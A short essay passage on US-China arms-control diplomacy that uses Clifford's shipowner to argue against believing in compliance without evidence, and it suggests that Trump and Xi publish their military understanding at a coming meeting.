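Treating China as though it were complying might encourage it to comply, but an official can do that by publicly keeping America's side of the bargain, without believing that China is complying. Holding that belief without evidence would only make the official slower to ask for inspections, like Clifford's shipowner, who convinced himself his ship was safe instead of having it checked.

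The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), written after the Beijing summit, predicted that future meetings would be about managing tensions and testing commitments, and that the underlying competition would not change. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If they published the text of the military understanding, with a definition of a major military action, each government would at least have a promise it could test.
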